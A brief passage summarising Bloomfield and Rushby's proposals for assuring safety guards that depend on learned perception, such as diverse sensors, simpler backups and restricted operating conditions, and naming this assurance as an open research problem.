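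For guards that depend on learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors, adding simpler backup systems and restricting the conditions in which the system may operate. They list the assurance of learned perception among the main unsolved research problems.
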